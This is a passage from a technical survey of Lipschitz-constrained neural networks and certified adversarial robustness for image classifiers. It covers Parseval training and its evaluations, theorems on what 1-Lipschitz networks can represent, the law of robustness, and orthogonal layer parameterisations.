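The choice of attack is the main weakness of all these experiments. Cisse and colleagues argued that FGSM is a reasonable model of an opponent who does not know the network, because its adversarial examples transfer between networks. But it does not represent a white-box attacker, who can take many steps. The norms also don't match, since the constraints limit stretching in the L2 norm while FGSM is designed for the L-infinity norm.

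### Why there is no guarantee

If every layer had a known Lipschitz constant of 1, the margin would give a certified radius. Parseval training does not achieve this, partly because small errors multiply across layers. If singular values exceed 1 by 5% in each of 28 layers, the network can stretch a change in its input by a factor of up to 3.9.

The final layer can also loosen the bound on the adversarial loss. If its spectral norm is 100, the bound is 100 times larger than if the norm were 1, even when the hidden layers satisfy the constraint exactly. Tsuzuku and colleagues object more generally that a bound on the loss is the wrong target, because rescaling the logits changes the Lipschitz constant but not the predictions. Unlike Parseval training, their method, Lipschitz-margin training, includes a term that makes the margin large relative to the Lipschitz constant.

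Batch normalisation does the most damage. For each channel of a layer's output, it subtracts the mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $c$:

$$h \ \leftarrow\ \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau}} + c,$$

where $\tau$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Once training is over, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are fixed, so the layer simply multiplies each channel by about $\gamma/\sigma$ and adds a constant. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest of these multipliers. Suppose a layer with perfectly orthonormal rows produces a channel with a standard deviation of 0.1. With $\gamma = 1$, batch normalisation multiplies that channel by 10, and with it any change an attacker has made there.

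The same step can cancel a limit on the weights. If a convolution's weights shrink to a third of their size, the standard deviation of its output also shrinks to a third. Batch normalisation divides by that standard deviation, so its result barely changes. The factor of 1/3 that compensates for overlapping patches therefore has almost no effect when batch normalisation directly follows the convolution.

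As Tsuzuku and colleagues point out, Cisse and colleagues used batch normalisation in their experiments but left it out of their analysis. Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, likewise conclude that Parseval training does not strictly enforce a Lipschitz limit, and attribute this to both batch normalisation and the very small $b$. They add that the training loss can still fall to zero, which they argue would require a large Lipschitz constant. Despite these objections, Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeat the original description in their 2025 survey, presenting Parseval networks as having layers with a Lipschitz constant below 1.

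One could still compute an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a finished Parseval network, including its batch normalisation, and derive a certified radius from it. Tsuzuku and colleagues tried this on SVHN with a 16-layer wide residual network. With Lipschitz-margin training, they certified an L2 radius above 0.029 for more than half of the test images, but they could not do as well for a Parseval network. A radius of 0.029 is about a fifth of the one commonly used in CIFAR-10 tests.

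Researchers also disagree about whether orthonormal rows are desirable. Because all the singular values are close to 1, a layer cannot easily suppress features that are irrelevant to the classification. Cisse and colleagues found that, in the fourth hidden layer of their fully connected CIFAR-10 network, 56% of the dimensions were needed to capture 99% of the variation in the layer's output after Parseval training, compared with 0.5% or less for the other networks. They saw this as better use of the network's capacity, but Tsuzuku and colleagues suspect that the unnecessary features give an attacker more to exploit. Neither group tested its explanation separately.

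### Iterative attacks

Later researchers trained their own Parseval networks and tested them with better attacks. *Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) used DeepFool as well as FGSM. The table gives the average perturbation DeepFool needed to cause a misclassification, as a share of the image's norm, and accuracy under FGSM at two perturbation sizes. The full size is the epsilon that reduced the accuracy of Yan and colleagues' own defended network to 50%.

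| Network | Training | DeepFool distance | FGSM, half size | FGSM, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Plain | 11.1% | 29.08% | 3.31% |
| | Parseval | 11.1% | 28.95% | 2.96% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Plain | 20.5% | 53.88% | 19.75% |
| | Parseval | 20.3% | 66.48% | 19.64% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Plain | 2.59% | 37.84% | 23.85% |
| | Parseval | 3.42% | 50.43% | 22.13% |
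| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | Plain | 4.20% | 49.22% | 33.56% |
| | Parseval | 4.33% | 49.75% | 17.74% |

On the small CIFAR-10 network, Parseval training increased the DeepFool distance by 32%, compared with 18% for adversarial training. On the other three networks, the distance barely changed. The MNIST convolutional network shows why FGSM is a poor guide to robustness. The network's accuracy against half-size FGSM perturbations rose by nearly 13 points, while its DeepFool distance fell slightly. Against full-size perturbations, all four Parseval networks were less accurate than the plain ones.

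This comparison may be unfair to Parseval training. Yan and colleagues were proposing a competing defence, and they fine-tuned networks already trained in the ordinary way. A weak constraint may need a full training run to take effect.

Tsuzuku and colleagues trained from scratch and followed the original SVHN set-up closely, with the same architecture and the same $b$ of 0.0001. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack for 100 iterations without restarts and measured accuracy at three L2 perturbation sizes:

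| Training | Clean images | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with weight decay | 98.31% | 72.38% | 20.98% | 2.02% |
| Parseval | 98.30% | 71.35% | 17.92% | 0.94% |

The Parseval network did slightly worse at every size. The differences are small and might disappear in another training run, but there is no sign of a benefit. The results also show how weak the original test was. For an image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, an L2 change of 0.5 is about 35 dB. Cisse and colleagues tested a Parseval network on SVHN with a slightly larger FGSM perturbation, at 33 dB, and it kept 88.47% accuracy.

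### Checks for gradient masking

The most favourable tests come from the group that later criticised the loose enforcement. Rosar Kos Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018), in *Laplacian Networks*, compared Parseval training with their own regulariser, which limits how much the distances between images of different classes change from one layer to the next. They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. Their version of Parseval training was stricter in that they set $b$ to 0.01, more than thirty times the original value, and updated whole matrices, but looser in that they kept batch normalisation. Each residual block took a plain average of its two inputs instead of learning the weights. Networks that combined the two methods were the most robust to both FGSM and DeepFool.

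The doctoral thesis *Graphs for deep learning representations* (Rosar Kos Lassance, 2020) added a 20-step PGD attack with an L-infinity epsilon of 0.01, or about 33 dB. Median accuracy was 1.18% for plain networks and 1.72% for Parseval networks. The competing regulariser reached 5.2%, and combining it with Parseval training gave 5.6%. Cisse and colleagues' plain CIFAR-10 network kept 67.21% accuracy under FGSM at a similar perturbation size. The networks are not the same, but most of the difference between the plain networks' 67.21% and 1.18% probably comes from the attack.

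To check for gradient masking, Rosar Kos Lassance also ran FGSM in a black-box setting, making the adversarial examples on one network and testing them on another. The fairest comparison uses the same examples against both targets:

| Network used to make the examples | Accuracy, plain network | Accuracy, Parseval network |
|---|---|---|
| Competing regulariser | 61.49% | 68.21% |
| Both methods combined | 72.51% | 73.87% |

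The Parseval network did better by 6.7 and 1.4 points. Since the attacker did not use its gradients, gradient masking cannot explain the difference, and Rosar Kos Lassance concludes that the improvement is real. However, all these results come from one-step attacks. Examples made on the plain network reduced the Parseval network's accuracy to 57.82%, the lowest figure for any black-box attack on it, while PGD using the Parseval network's own gradients reduced it to 1.72%. One would expect the direct attack to have little success against a network with masked gradients.

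Some of the gain may come from better classification in general. On CIFAR-100, Parseval training raised accuracy under FGSM from 20.5% to 22.0%, but it raised clean accuracy by almost as much, from 78.7% to 80.1%. Lassance and colleagues found a similar pattern with 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Parseval training cut the average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 31.6% to 30.5%, and the error on clean images from 11.9% to 10.2%. Corruption therefore added 19.7 points of error to the plain network and 20.3 to the Parseval one, so by this measure the Parseval network was no less sensitive to changes in its input.

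Rosar Kos Lassance also estimated the slope directly by adding random noise to 1,000 training images. Over larger distances, Parseval networks had a gentler slope than plain ones. But the estimate rose quickly as the distance from the images increased, which suggests that the output could still change sharply close to the data. The true slopes may be higher because the estimate relies on sampling.

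### Tests with stricter constraints

All the residual networks above used batch normalisation, so their results cannot show how well Parseval constraints work when a network satisfies them. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, came closer to testing that. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units and $b = 1/2$, and confirmed that the final weight matrices satisfied the orthogonality constraint. One version used ReLUs and another used MaxMin, an activation function that sorts its inputs in pairs. For CIFAR-10, both the classifier and the attacker worked on 512 features from a separate residual network, so the results don't measure robustness to changes in pixels.

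Cranko and colleagues attacked the models with 100 steps of PGD, using cross-entropy loss in one attack and a Carlini–Wagner loss based on the logits in the other. Under L2 and L-infinity perturbations, their Lipschitz-constrained Gaussian kernel machine was more accurate than both Parseval versions on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and the CIFAR-10 features. They did not include an unconstrained network, so the comparison does not show how much Parseval training contributed.

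The cross-entropy attack was the more effective one against the Parseval networks, which is evidence that softmax saturation had not shrunk their gradients. Saturation would have made it the less effective attack, as happened with defensive distillation. Cranko and colleagues also plotted the input gradients and found that, on the MaxMin network, an attacker could easily follow them to lower the loss for a chosen wrong class.

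Parseval training therefore does not appear to mask gradients. Against iterative attacks, its benefit is a modest increase in the distance to the decision boundary for some networks and nothing for others. The larger improvements in the original paper mostly reflect the limits of FGSM.

There seems to be no published AutoAttack result for a Parseval network. The batch-normalised version is unlikely to score well, because Croce and Hein's AutoAttack includes PGD, which left it with 1.72% accuracy at a third of the usual epsilon of 8/255. The closest test is of BCOP, a later network whose convolutions are orthogonal by construction. Liang and Huang, in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, ran AutoAttack on a released BCOP network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and measured 8.4% accuracy, compared with 72.2% on clean images. The best adversarially trained networks of the time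 kept 59.5%. However, BCOP's constraint applies to the L2 norm, and changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an L2 change of 1.74, about twelve times the radius commonly used in L2 tests on CIFAR-10.

Liang and Huang also question whether limiting each layer's norm is the right approach. In their experiments, weight decay, clipping of singular values and a new penalty on layer norms all improved accuracy on clean images but could slightly reduce robustness. They also found that networks trained with three kinds of adversarial training had layer norms about as large as those of non-robust networks, or larger. A network can evidently become robust without small layer norms, because how much it amplifies a small change to an image also depends on how its layers combine.

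## What a network with a small Lipschitz constant can represent

If images with different labels were very close together, the output of any classifier that labelled them all correctly would have to change quickly between them. Smoothness would then reduce accuracy, however well the network was built. Whether it must reduce accuracy in practice depends on the distances between classes, the functions a constrained network can compute, and which of those functions training produces.

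### Distances between classes

Huster and colleagues prove that smoothness need not cost any accuracy on a fixed dataset. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and any two points with different labels are more than $c$ apart. Put a cone of height 1 on every positive point and an upside-down cone on every negative one, each with slope $2/c$:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - \frac{2}{c}\|x - x^+\| & \text{if } \|x-x^+\| < c/2,\\ -1 + \frac{2}{c}\|x - x^-\| & \text{if } \|x-x^-\| < c/2,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

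where $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the nearest positive and negative points. Each cone reaches zero at distance $c/2$, so cones of opposite sign never overlap. The function has Lipschitz constant $2/c$ and keeps the correct sign within $c/2$ of every point. For several classes, one such function per class is enough.

Huster and colleagues also measured $c$ on real images. In each norm, 95% of the images are at least this far from the nearest image with another label:

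| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $c$, L2 | 4.06 | 4.58 |
| Radius $c/2$, L2 | 2.03 | 2.29 |
| Distance $c$, L-infinity | 0.980 | 0.392 |
| Radius $c/2$, L-infinity | 0.490 | 0.196 |

On CIFAR-10, the L2 radius is 16 times the usual test radius of 0.141, and the L-infinity radius is about six times the usual 8/255.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, instead measured the smallest distances between images of different classes. A classifier can be right everywhere within $\epsilon$ of every image only if these distances are at least $2\epsilon$. The table gives the minimum L-infinity distances, excluding a handful of images that were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

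| Dataset | Between test and training images | Between training images | Distance needed ($2\epsilon$ in their tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.01 |

Every distance exceeds $2\epsilon$, although on SVHN by a factor of only about 1.5. For classes at least $2r$ apart, Yang and colleagues give class $i$ the score $\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } i)/r$ and predict the class with the lowest score. At an image of class $y$, the score for $y$ is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the image by less than $r$ changes each score by less than 1, so the score for $y$ stays lowest. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in these datasets.

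### From existence to learning

Both constructions look up stored images. Huster and colleagues' function returns 0 for any new image farther than $c/2$ from all the training images, and they expect it to generalise poorly. Yang and colleagues' rule needs every possible image of each class. Given only the training images, it becomes the nearest-neighbour classifier. By the measured distances, a test image of a cat is not very close to any training image of a dog, but it may be no closer to a training image of a cat. Two photographs of cats can easily be just as far apart, because a single pixel value can determine their L-infinity distance.

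*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that robust classifiers can exist but be nearly impossible to learn. It constructs a family of classification problems, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A learning algorithm can find a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy on any of them, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family. The sign of one feature gives the label, and an attacker can flip it. The other features also determine the label, and small changes can't disguise them, but the rule linking them to the label differs between problems, and a training sample contains too little information to learn it. The theorem averages over arbitrary rules, so it doesn't show that photographs are this hard to classify robustly, and human vision suggests that they aren't.

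Experiments with adversarial training show a large gap in robustness between training and test images. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept about 93% accuracy under 10-step PGD on its training images but only 43.5% on test images. Dropout raised a TRADES-trained network's accuracy on attacked test images from 48.6% to 52.3%. These networks could evidently fit a robust boundary to their training images.

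Huster and colleagues found that small MNIST networks failed to fit the training data when the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was penalised. The robustness certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones. A stronger penalty lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates, and adding layers helped little. The poor fit suggests that the constraint excluded functions needed to fit the data.

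### What layer-by-layer bounds rule out

The simplest such case is the absolute value function, whose usual ReLU network has a layer-by-layer L-infinity bound of 2, twice the true constant. Huster and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of ReLU layers gives a smaller bound. For a function of one variable, they define $I$ as the sum of all the changes in its slope plus the absolute slopes at the far left and far right. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so $I = 4$.

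Their theorem states that a ReLU network whose layer constants multiply to $k$ has $I \le 2k$ along any line through its input space, if the line is scaled so that one unit along it is an L-infinity distance of 1. The proof follows $I$ through the network:

1. A straight line with slope $w$ has $I = 2|w|$, which is at most 2 at the input.
2. A ReLU cannot increase $I$. If it cuts off a dip, the slope passes through zero on its way from negative to positive, which adds nothing to the total change. If it cuts off a tail, the slope at that end becomes zero, but the slope changes by the same amount on the way there.
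3. A linear layer multiplies $I$ by at most the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, which is the layer's L-infinity constant.

For $|x|$, $4 \le 2k$ gives $k \ge 2$. The minimum $k$ is larger for more complicated functions. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and $m$ turning points has $I = 2m + 2$, so $k$ must be at least $m+1$. With nine turning points, the layer-by-layer bound is at least ten times the true Lipschitz constant, and any certified radius based on it is at most a tenth of the radius the true constant would give.

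Bounding two layers together avoids the problem for $|x|$, because the bound can account for how their weights combine. Huster and colleagues found that this gave better certificates on MNIST, but also constructed a 1-Lipschitz function for which the joint bound is still 2.

They extend the limit to the L2 norm using an inequality that is false in general. For example, a layer that copies one number into two has an L-infinity constant of 1 but an L2 constant of 1.41. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) gives a separate proof for L2. If every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, no layer can lengthen the gradient during backpropagation. For the network to have slope 1 almost everywhere, as $|x|$ does, no layer can shorten the gradient either. A ReLU that is off sets its part of the gradient to zero, so every ReLU that affects the output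 must stay on. The network is then linear and cannot represent $|x|$. The same holds for the sigmoid and any other activation function that acts on one unit at a time, never decreases and has slope at most 1.

Anil and colleagues trained MNIST networks with a permitted Lipschitz constant of 10, and the steepest slopes they observed in the ReLU network were closer to 8. With tighter limits on the Lipschitz constant, more ReLUs stayed on for most images. In the worst case, about 10% of the ReLUs were always on, so they acted linearly.

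### Sorting units

Anil and colleagues replace the ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin and turns the pair (−1, 3) into (3, −1). Sorting only rearranges the values, so the gradient keeps its norm when it passes back through the activation.

A MaxMin network can compute $|x|$ exactly. The first layer produces $x/\sqrt{2}$ and $-x/\sqrt{2}$, sorting gives $|x|/\sqrt{2}$ and $-|x|/\sqrt{2}$, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by $\sqrt{2}$. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1, so the bound on the Lipschitz constant equals its true value, 1.

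To compare activation functions, Anil and colleagues chose pairs of distributions for which the largest possible difference in average output, over all 1-Lipschitz functions, is exactly 1. Reaching it requires a cone with slope 1. The trained networks, all with spectral norms of at most 1, achieved these differences:

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
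|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

They also prove that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired on a bounded region. The proof adapts the Stone–Weierstrass approximation theorem. The adapted theorem applies if the networks can take, at any two points, any two values that the Lipschitz condition allows, and if the maximum and minimum of two networks are also networks of the same kind. Linear functions meet the first condition. The second holds because sorting the outputs of two networks run side by side gives their maximum and minimum.

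Stacking two matrices that act on the same input, each with a spectral norm of 1, can raise the spectral norm to 1.41 but leaves the largest row sum unchanged. The theorem therefore limits row sums in every layer after the first, even when the change to the image is measured in L2 distance. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) also uses mixed norms to analyse the Euclidean case. Anil and colleagues left open whether the result holds when every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1, the constraint they found easier to train with, but they had not found a Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate in practice.

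### ReLUs in residual networks

Sorting is not the only way around the obstacle. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual blocks of the form

$$x \ \mapsto\ x - \tau\, W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}.$$

Each block is 1-Lipschitz as a whole, although this can't be seen by bounding its two branches separately. With a single input, $W = 1$, $b = 0$ and $\tau = 2$, the block computes $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$. The slope changes from 1 to −1 when the ReLU switches on, so its absolute value stays at 1. With two inputs and $W = (-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the block swaps the inputs when the second is larger, so it can do everything MaxMin does.

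Murari and colleagues prove that networks of these blocks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Their first theorem leaves the opening linear layer unconstrained and requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce in training. The second explicitly constrains every layer and needs only $d+3$ units per layer for $d$ inputs, but it adds further linear layers between the blocks. Neither theorem covers the usual practice of giving the opening layer a norm of 1.

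Brau and colleagues note that the general case of several outputs is still open. This matters less for classification, because each logit could be approximated with its own 1-Lipschitz network. The margin would then shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance instead of $\sqrt{2}$, so the certified radius would be at worst about 30% smaller. None of these theorems limits the number of layers, and a network that approximates a complicated function may have to be very large.

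### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower limit on size. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy training points in $d$ dimensions, its L2 Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A model with about $n$ parameters can fit the data, but it needs about $nd$ parameters to do so with a Lipschitz constant near 1. The theorem makes these assumptions:

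- The labels contain real noise, so the inputs do not fully determine them, and the model's training error is below the noise level.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that the output of any Lipschitz function is close to its average for almost all inputs. This holds for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, for example, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
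- Small changes in the parameters cause only limited changes in the output, and the parameters are not enormous.

The proof begins with one fixed function of Lipschitz constant $L$. By isoperimetry, the function is nearly constant, so it matches one randomly labelled point with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, provided both labels occur often enough. The probability that it matches all $n$ points is then at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit the data only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law, $L \gtrsim \sqrt{nd/p}$.

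MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so $nd$ is about 47 million, compared with about 154 million for CIFAR-10. For a network with one million parameters on MNIST, the formula gives $\sqrt{47} \approx 6.9$, with inputs scaled to a length of about 1. The formula shows only how the limit scales, because the original theorem, as *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates it, includes a factor of at most 1/512 for inputs like these. That factor lowers the guaranteed value from 6.9 to about 0.013, and a logarithmic term reduces it further.

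The law is consistent with the constructions based on stored images. Bubeck and Sellke fit the data smoothly with $n(d+1)$ parameters by placing a bump on each training point and storing its coordinates and label. Huster and colleagues do much the same with cones. Distilling a large network into a small one cannot avoid the limit, because the result is still a small network. Distillation lowers the limit by at most a factor logarithmic in the size of the large network.

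Bubeck and Sellke also apply the law to real images, and call this highly speculative. They replace the number of pixels with a smaller effective dimension, because images fill only a small part of pixel space. For MNIST, they predict one to ten million parameters, based on an effective dimension between 15 and 150. The robust networks in Mądry and colleagues' experiments had between 200,000 and three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predict 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robust networks of the time had. The prediction depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which nobody knows how to measure reliably for this purpose. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which with 14 million images would give only 560 million parameters, a size that existing networks had already reached.

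A model can also avoid the law by stopping training at the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke point to experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. The law applies to any fit below the noise level, although *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it applies only to an exact fit. The paper is right that an approximate fit may avoid the law. It also points out that the law covers only the L2 norm, although Bubeck and Sellke expect a version for L-infinity.

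The law also concerns the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy labels exactly while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. A network with a large Lipschitz constant is therefore not necessarily fragile near real images, although the large constant weakens any certificate based on it.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions without isoperimetry, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* covers models with several outputs, such as classifiers. The noise assumption is harder to remove because, without it, a small smooth model might fit the data perfectly, and then no such limit could hold.

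### How the loss sets the balance

Béthune and colleagues argue that the loss causes the low accuracy that researchers have blamed on the Lipschitz constraint. Since rescaling the logits leaves the decision boundary unchanged, a 1-Lipschitz function can have any boundary. One such function is the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. Its slope is 1 almost everywhere, and its certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels, so the constraint does not stop a network from memorising data. However, a boundary that winds between randomly labelled images may leave little room for certificates.

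The scale of the loss does matter once the network can no longer enlarge its own logits. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$ and a single score $f$, Béthune and colleagues use the loss

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-\tau y f(x)}\big).$$

Here $\tau$ multiplies the score, so it is the inverse of the softmax temperature $T$. Raising $\tau$ has the same effect as allowing a larger Lipschitz constant. An unconstrained network can make up for any $\tau$ by changing its weights, and its Lipschitz constant grows without limit as the training loss approaches zero.

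Compare a misclassified image, with $yf = -0.2$, and a correctly classified one, with $yf = 2$. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each image influences training:

| $\tau$ | Influence of the misclassified image, relative to the correct one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 10 | about 430 million |

At $\tau = 0.1$, increasing the margin on a correctly classified image reduces the loss almost as much as fixing an error. As $\tau$ approaches zero, training maximises the average of $yf$, in which the certified radius of each misclassified image counts as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of classes that do not overlap, the resulting classifier's error rate comes arbitrarily close to 50%. A high $\tau$ concentrates training on errors and images near the boundary, which raises accuracy on the training data but also the risk of overfitting.

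The default in most software is $\tau = 1$, to which Béthune and colleagues partly attribute the poor accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks in earlier work. With a better-chosen loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. The hinge loss, $\max(0, m - yf)$, offers similar control through the choice of margin $m$, because the loss on an image is zero once $yf$ reaches $m$.

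Changing the loss parameters $\tau$ or $m$ moved the small CIFAR-10 networks along a curve, with higher clean accuracy at one end and higher robust accuracy at the other. So these parameters determine a network's position on the curve, which is specific to the architecture and training set.

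## Layers and losses for networks with a proven Lipschitz constant

Parseval training pushes each layer's Lipschitz constant towards 1 but doesn't guarantee that it gets there. A certificate needs a proven upper bound on the whole network's constant. Researchers either compute this bound from the trained weights or restrict the weights so that they know the bound in advance. One run of the network then gives both a prediction and a certified radius, but training still has to make that radius large enough to be useful.

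### Training against a computed bound

Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes an upper bound $L$ on the network's Lipschitz constant at every training step. The margin must exceed $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to certify a radius $c$, so they add this amount to every logit except that of the correct class before computing the loss.

For example, an image has logits (4, 1, 0), the first class is correct, and the target radius is 0.141. If $L = 10$, the loss adds about 2 to each incorrect logit, giving (4, 3, 2), and the probability of the correct class falls from 0.94 to 0.67. If $L = 20$, the logits become (4, 5, 4), and the image counts as misclassified in the loss. Gradient descent can reduce this loss by widening the margin or by lowering $L$, because the bound is a differentiable function of the weights.

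Enlarging the logits now reduces the loss only on images that already have the required radius. Multiplying the logits by 100 also multiplies $L$ by 100, so for an image without that radius, (4, 5, 4) becomes (400, 500, 400) and the loss rises from 1.55 to 100. The choice of $c$ still matters, because for an extremely large $c$ the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly smooth but useless as a classifier.

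Tsuzuku and colleagues find $L$ using power iteration, a standard way to estimate a spectral norm. It starts with a random vector, applies the layer and then its transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that the layer stretches most. For a layer that multiplies one input by 3 and another by 1, starting from equal amounts of both, the successive estimates are 2.24, 2.98 and 2.9998. Backpropagation supplies the transpose step automatically, so the same code works for a convolution alone or combined with its batch normalisation. During training, one iteration per step is enough if it continues from the previous step's vector, and it takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch.

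The Lipschitz bounds of layers applied in sequence multiply. If two branches have bounds $L_1$ and $L_2$, the combined bound is $L_1 + L_2$ when their outputs are summed and $\sqrt{L_1^2 + L_2^2}$ when they are concatenated.

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large. This is harmless during training, but the final certificate needs either full convergence or an allowance for the remaining error. Tsuzuku and colleagues derive such an allowance. They guarantee only about a 20% probability that it is large enough with a single random start, but this guaranteed probability quickly approaches 1 as the number of starts grows.

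### Where to impose the constraint

Brau and colleagues group the later methods by where they impose the constraint:

- **In the loss.** A penalty pulls the weights towards the permitted set, as in Parseval training. It competes with the classification loss, so nobody knows the final constant until training ends.
- **In a map.** The optimiser changes free parameters $\theta$, and a fixed formula $\Phi$ turns them into weights $W = \Phi(\theta)$ that satisfy the constraint for every $\theta$. After training, one can usually store $W$ and discard $\theta$, so the map adds nothing to the cost of running the network.
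- **In the optimiser.** The weights start inside the permitted set, and every update moves them to another point inside it.

The permitted set usually consists of matrices with a spectral norm of at most 1, or of orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. Orthogonal matrices have the advantage of preserving the length of every vector. A layer with singular values of 1 and 0.3 also satisfies the spectral norm limit, but ten successive layers like this could shrink a useful difference between two images to about six millionths of its size. The network's real slope would then be far below the bound, and its margins would be smaller than they could be under the constraint.

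### Maps from free parameters to weights

Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues proposed for image generators in 2018, is the simplest map. It divides a matrix by its spectral norm, usually estimated by power iteration, so that the largest singular value becomes 1. This also shrinks singular values that were already small enough. For example, 3 and 1 become 1 and 0.33.

The Cayley transform makes all the singular values equal to 1. It starts from any square matrix $\theta$ and forms $A = \theta - \theta^\top$, which changes sign when transposed. The weight matrix is

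$$Q = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}.$$

With two inputs, $A$ has only one free number, $a$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & a \\ -a & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{1+a^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1-a^2 & -2a \\ 2a & 1-a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For $a = 0.5$ this gives

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column has length $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1$, and the columns are perpendicular because $0.6 \times (-0.8) + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. So $Q$ is orthogonal, and in this case it is a rotation by about 53 degrees. The same holds at any size. Transposing swaps $I - A$ and $I + A$, so

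$$Q^\top Q = (I-A)^{-1}(I+A)(I-A)(I+A)^{-1},$$

and the two middle factors can change places, after which everything cancels to $I$. As Luo and colleagues note, the transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue. With two inputs, this excludes the half-turn and every reflection.

Almost-orthogonal rescaling (AOL), by Prach and Lampert, avoids matrix inversion. It multiplies $\theta$ by a diagonal matrix:

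$$W = \theta D^{-1/2}, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j \big|(\theta^\top\theta)_{ij}\big|.$$

The entries of $\theta^\top\theta$ are the products of pairs of columns, so $D_{ii}$ measures how long column $i$ is and how much it overlaps with the others. This makes $D$ large enough that $x^\top\theta^\top\theta x \le x^\top D x$ for every $x$, and substituting $D^{-1/2}x$ for $x$ gives $\|Wx\| \le \|x\|$. If the columns are perpendicular, $D$ contains only their squared lengths and $W$ is exactly orthogonal. Overlapping columns lose some length. For

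$$\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the diagonal of $D$ is (2, 3), and $W$ has singular values of 1 and 0.41. In practice, training tends to bring AOL layers close to orthogonal by the end, according to Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*.

Block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layers come from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. They use a free matrix $V$ with fewer columns than rows:

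$$W = I - 2P, \qquad P = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

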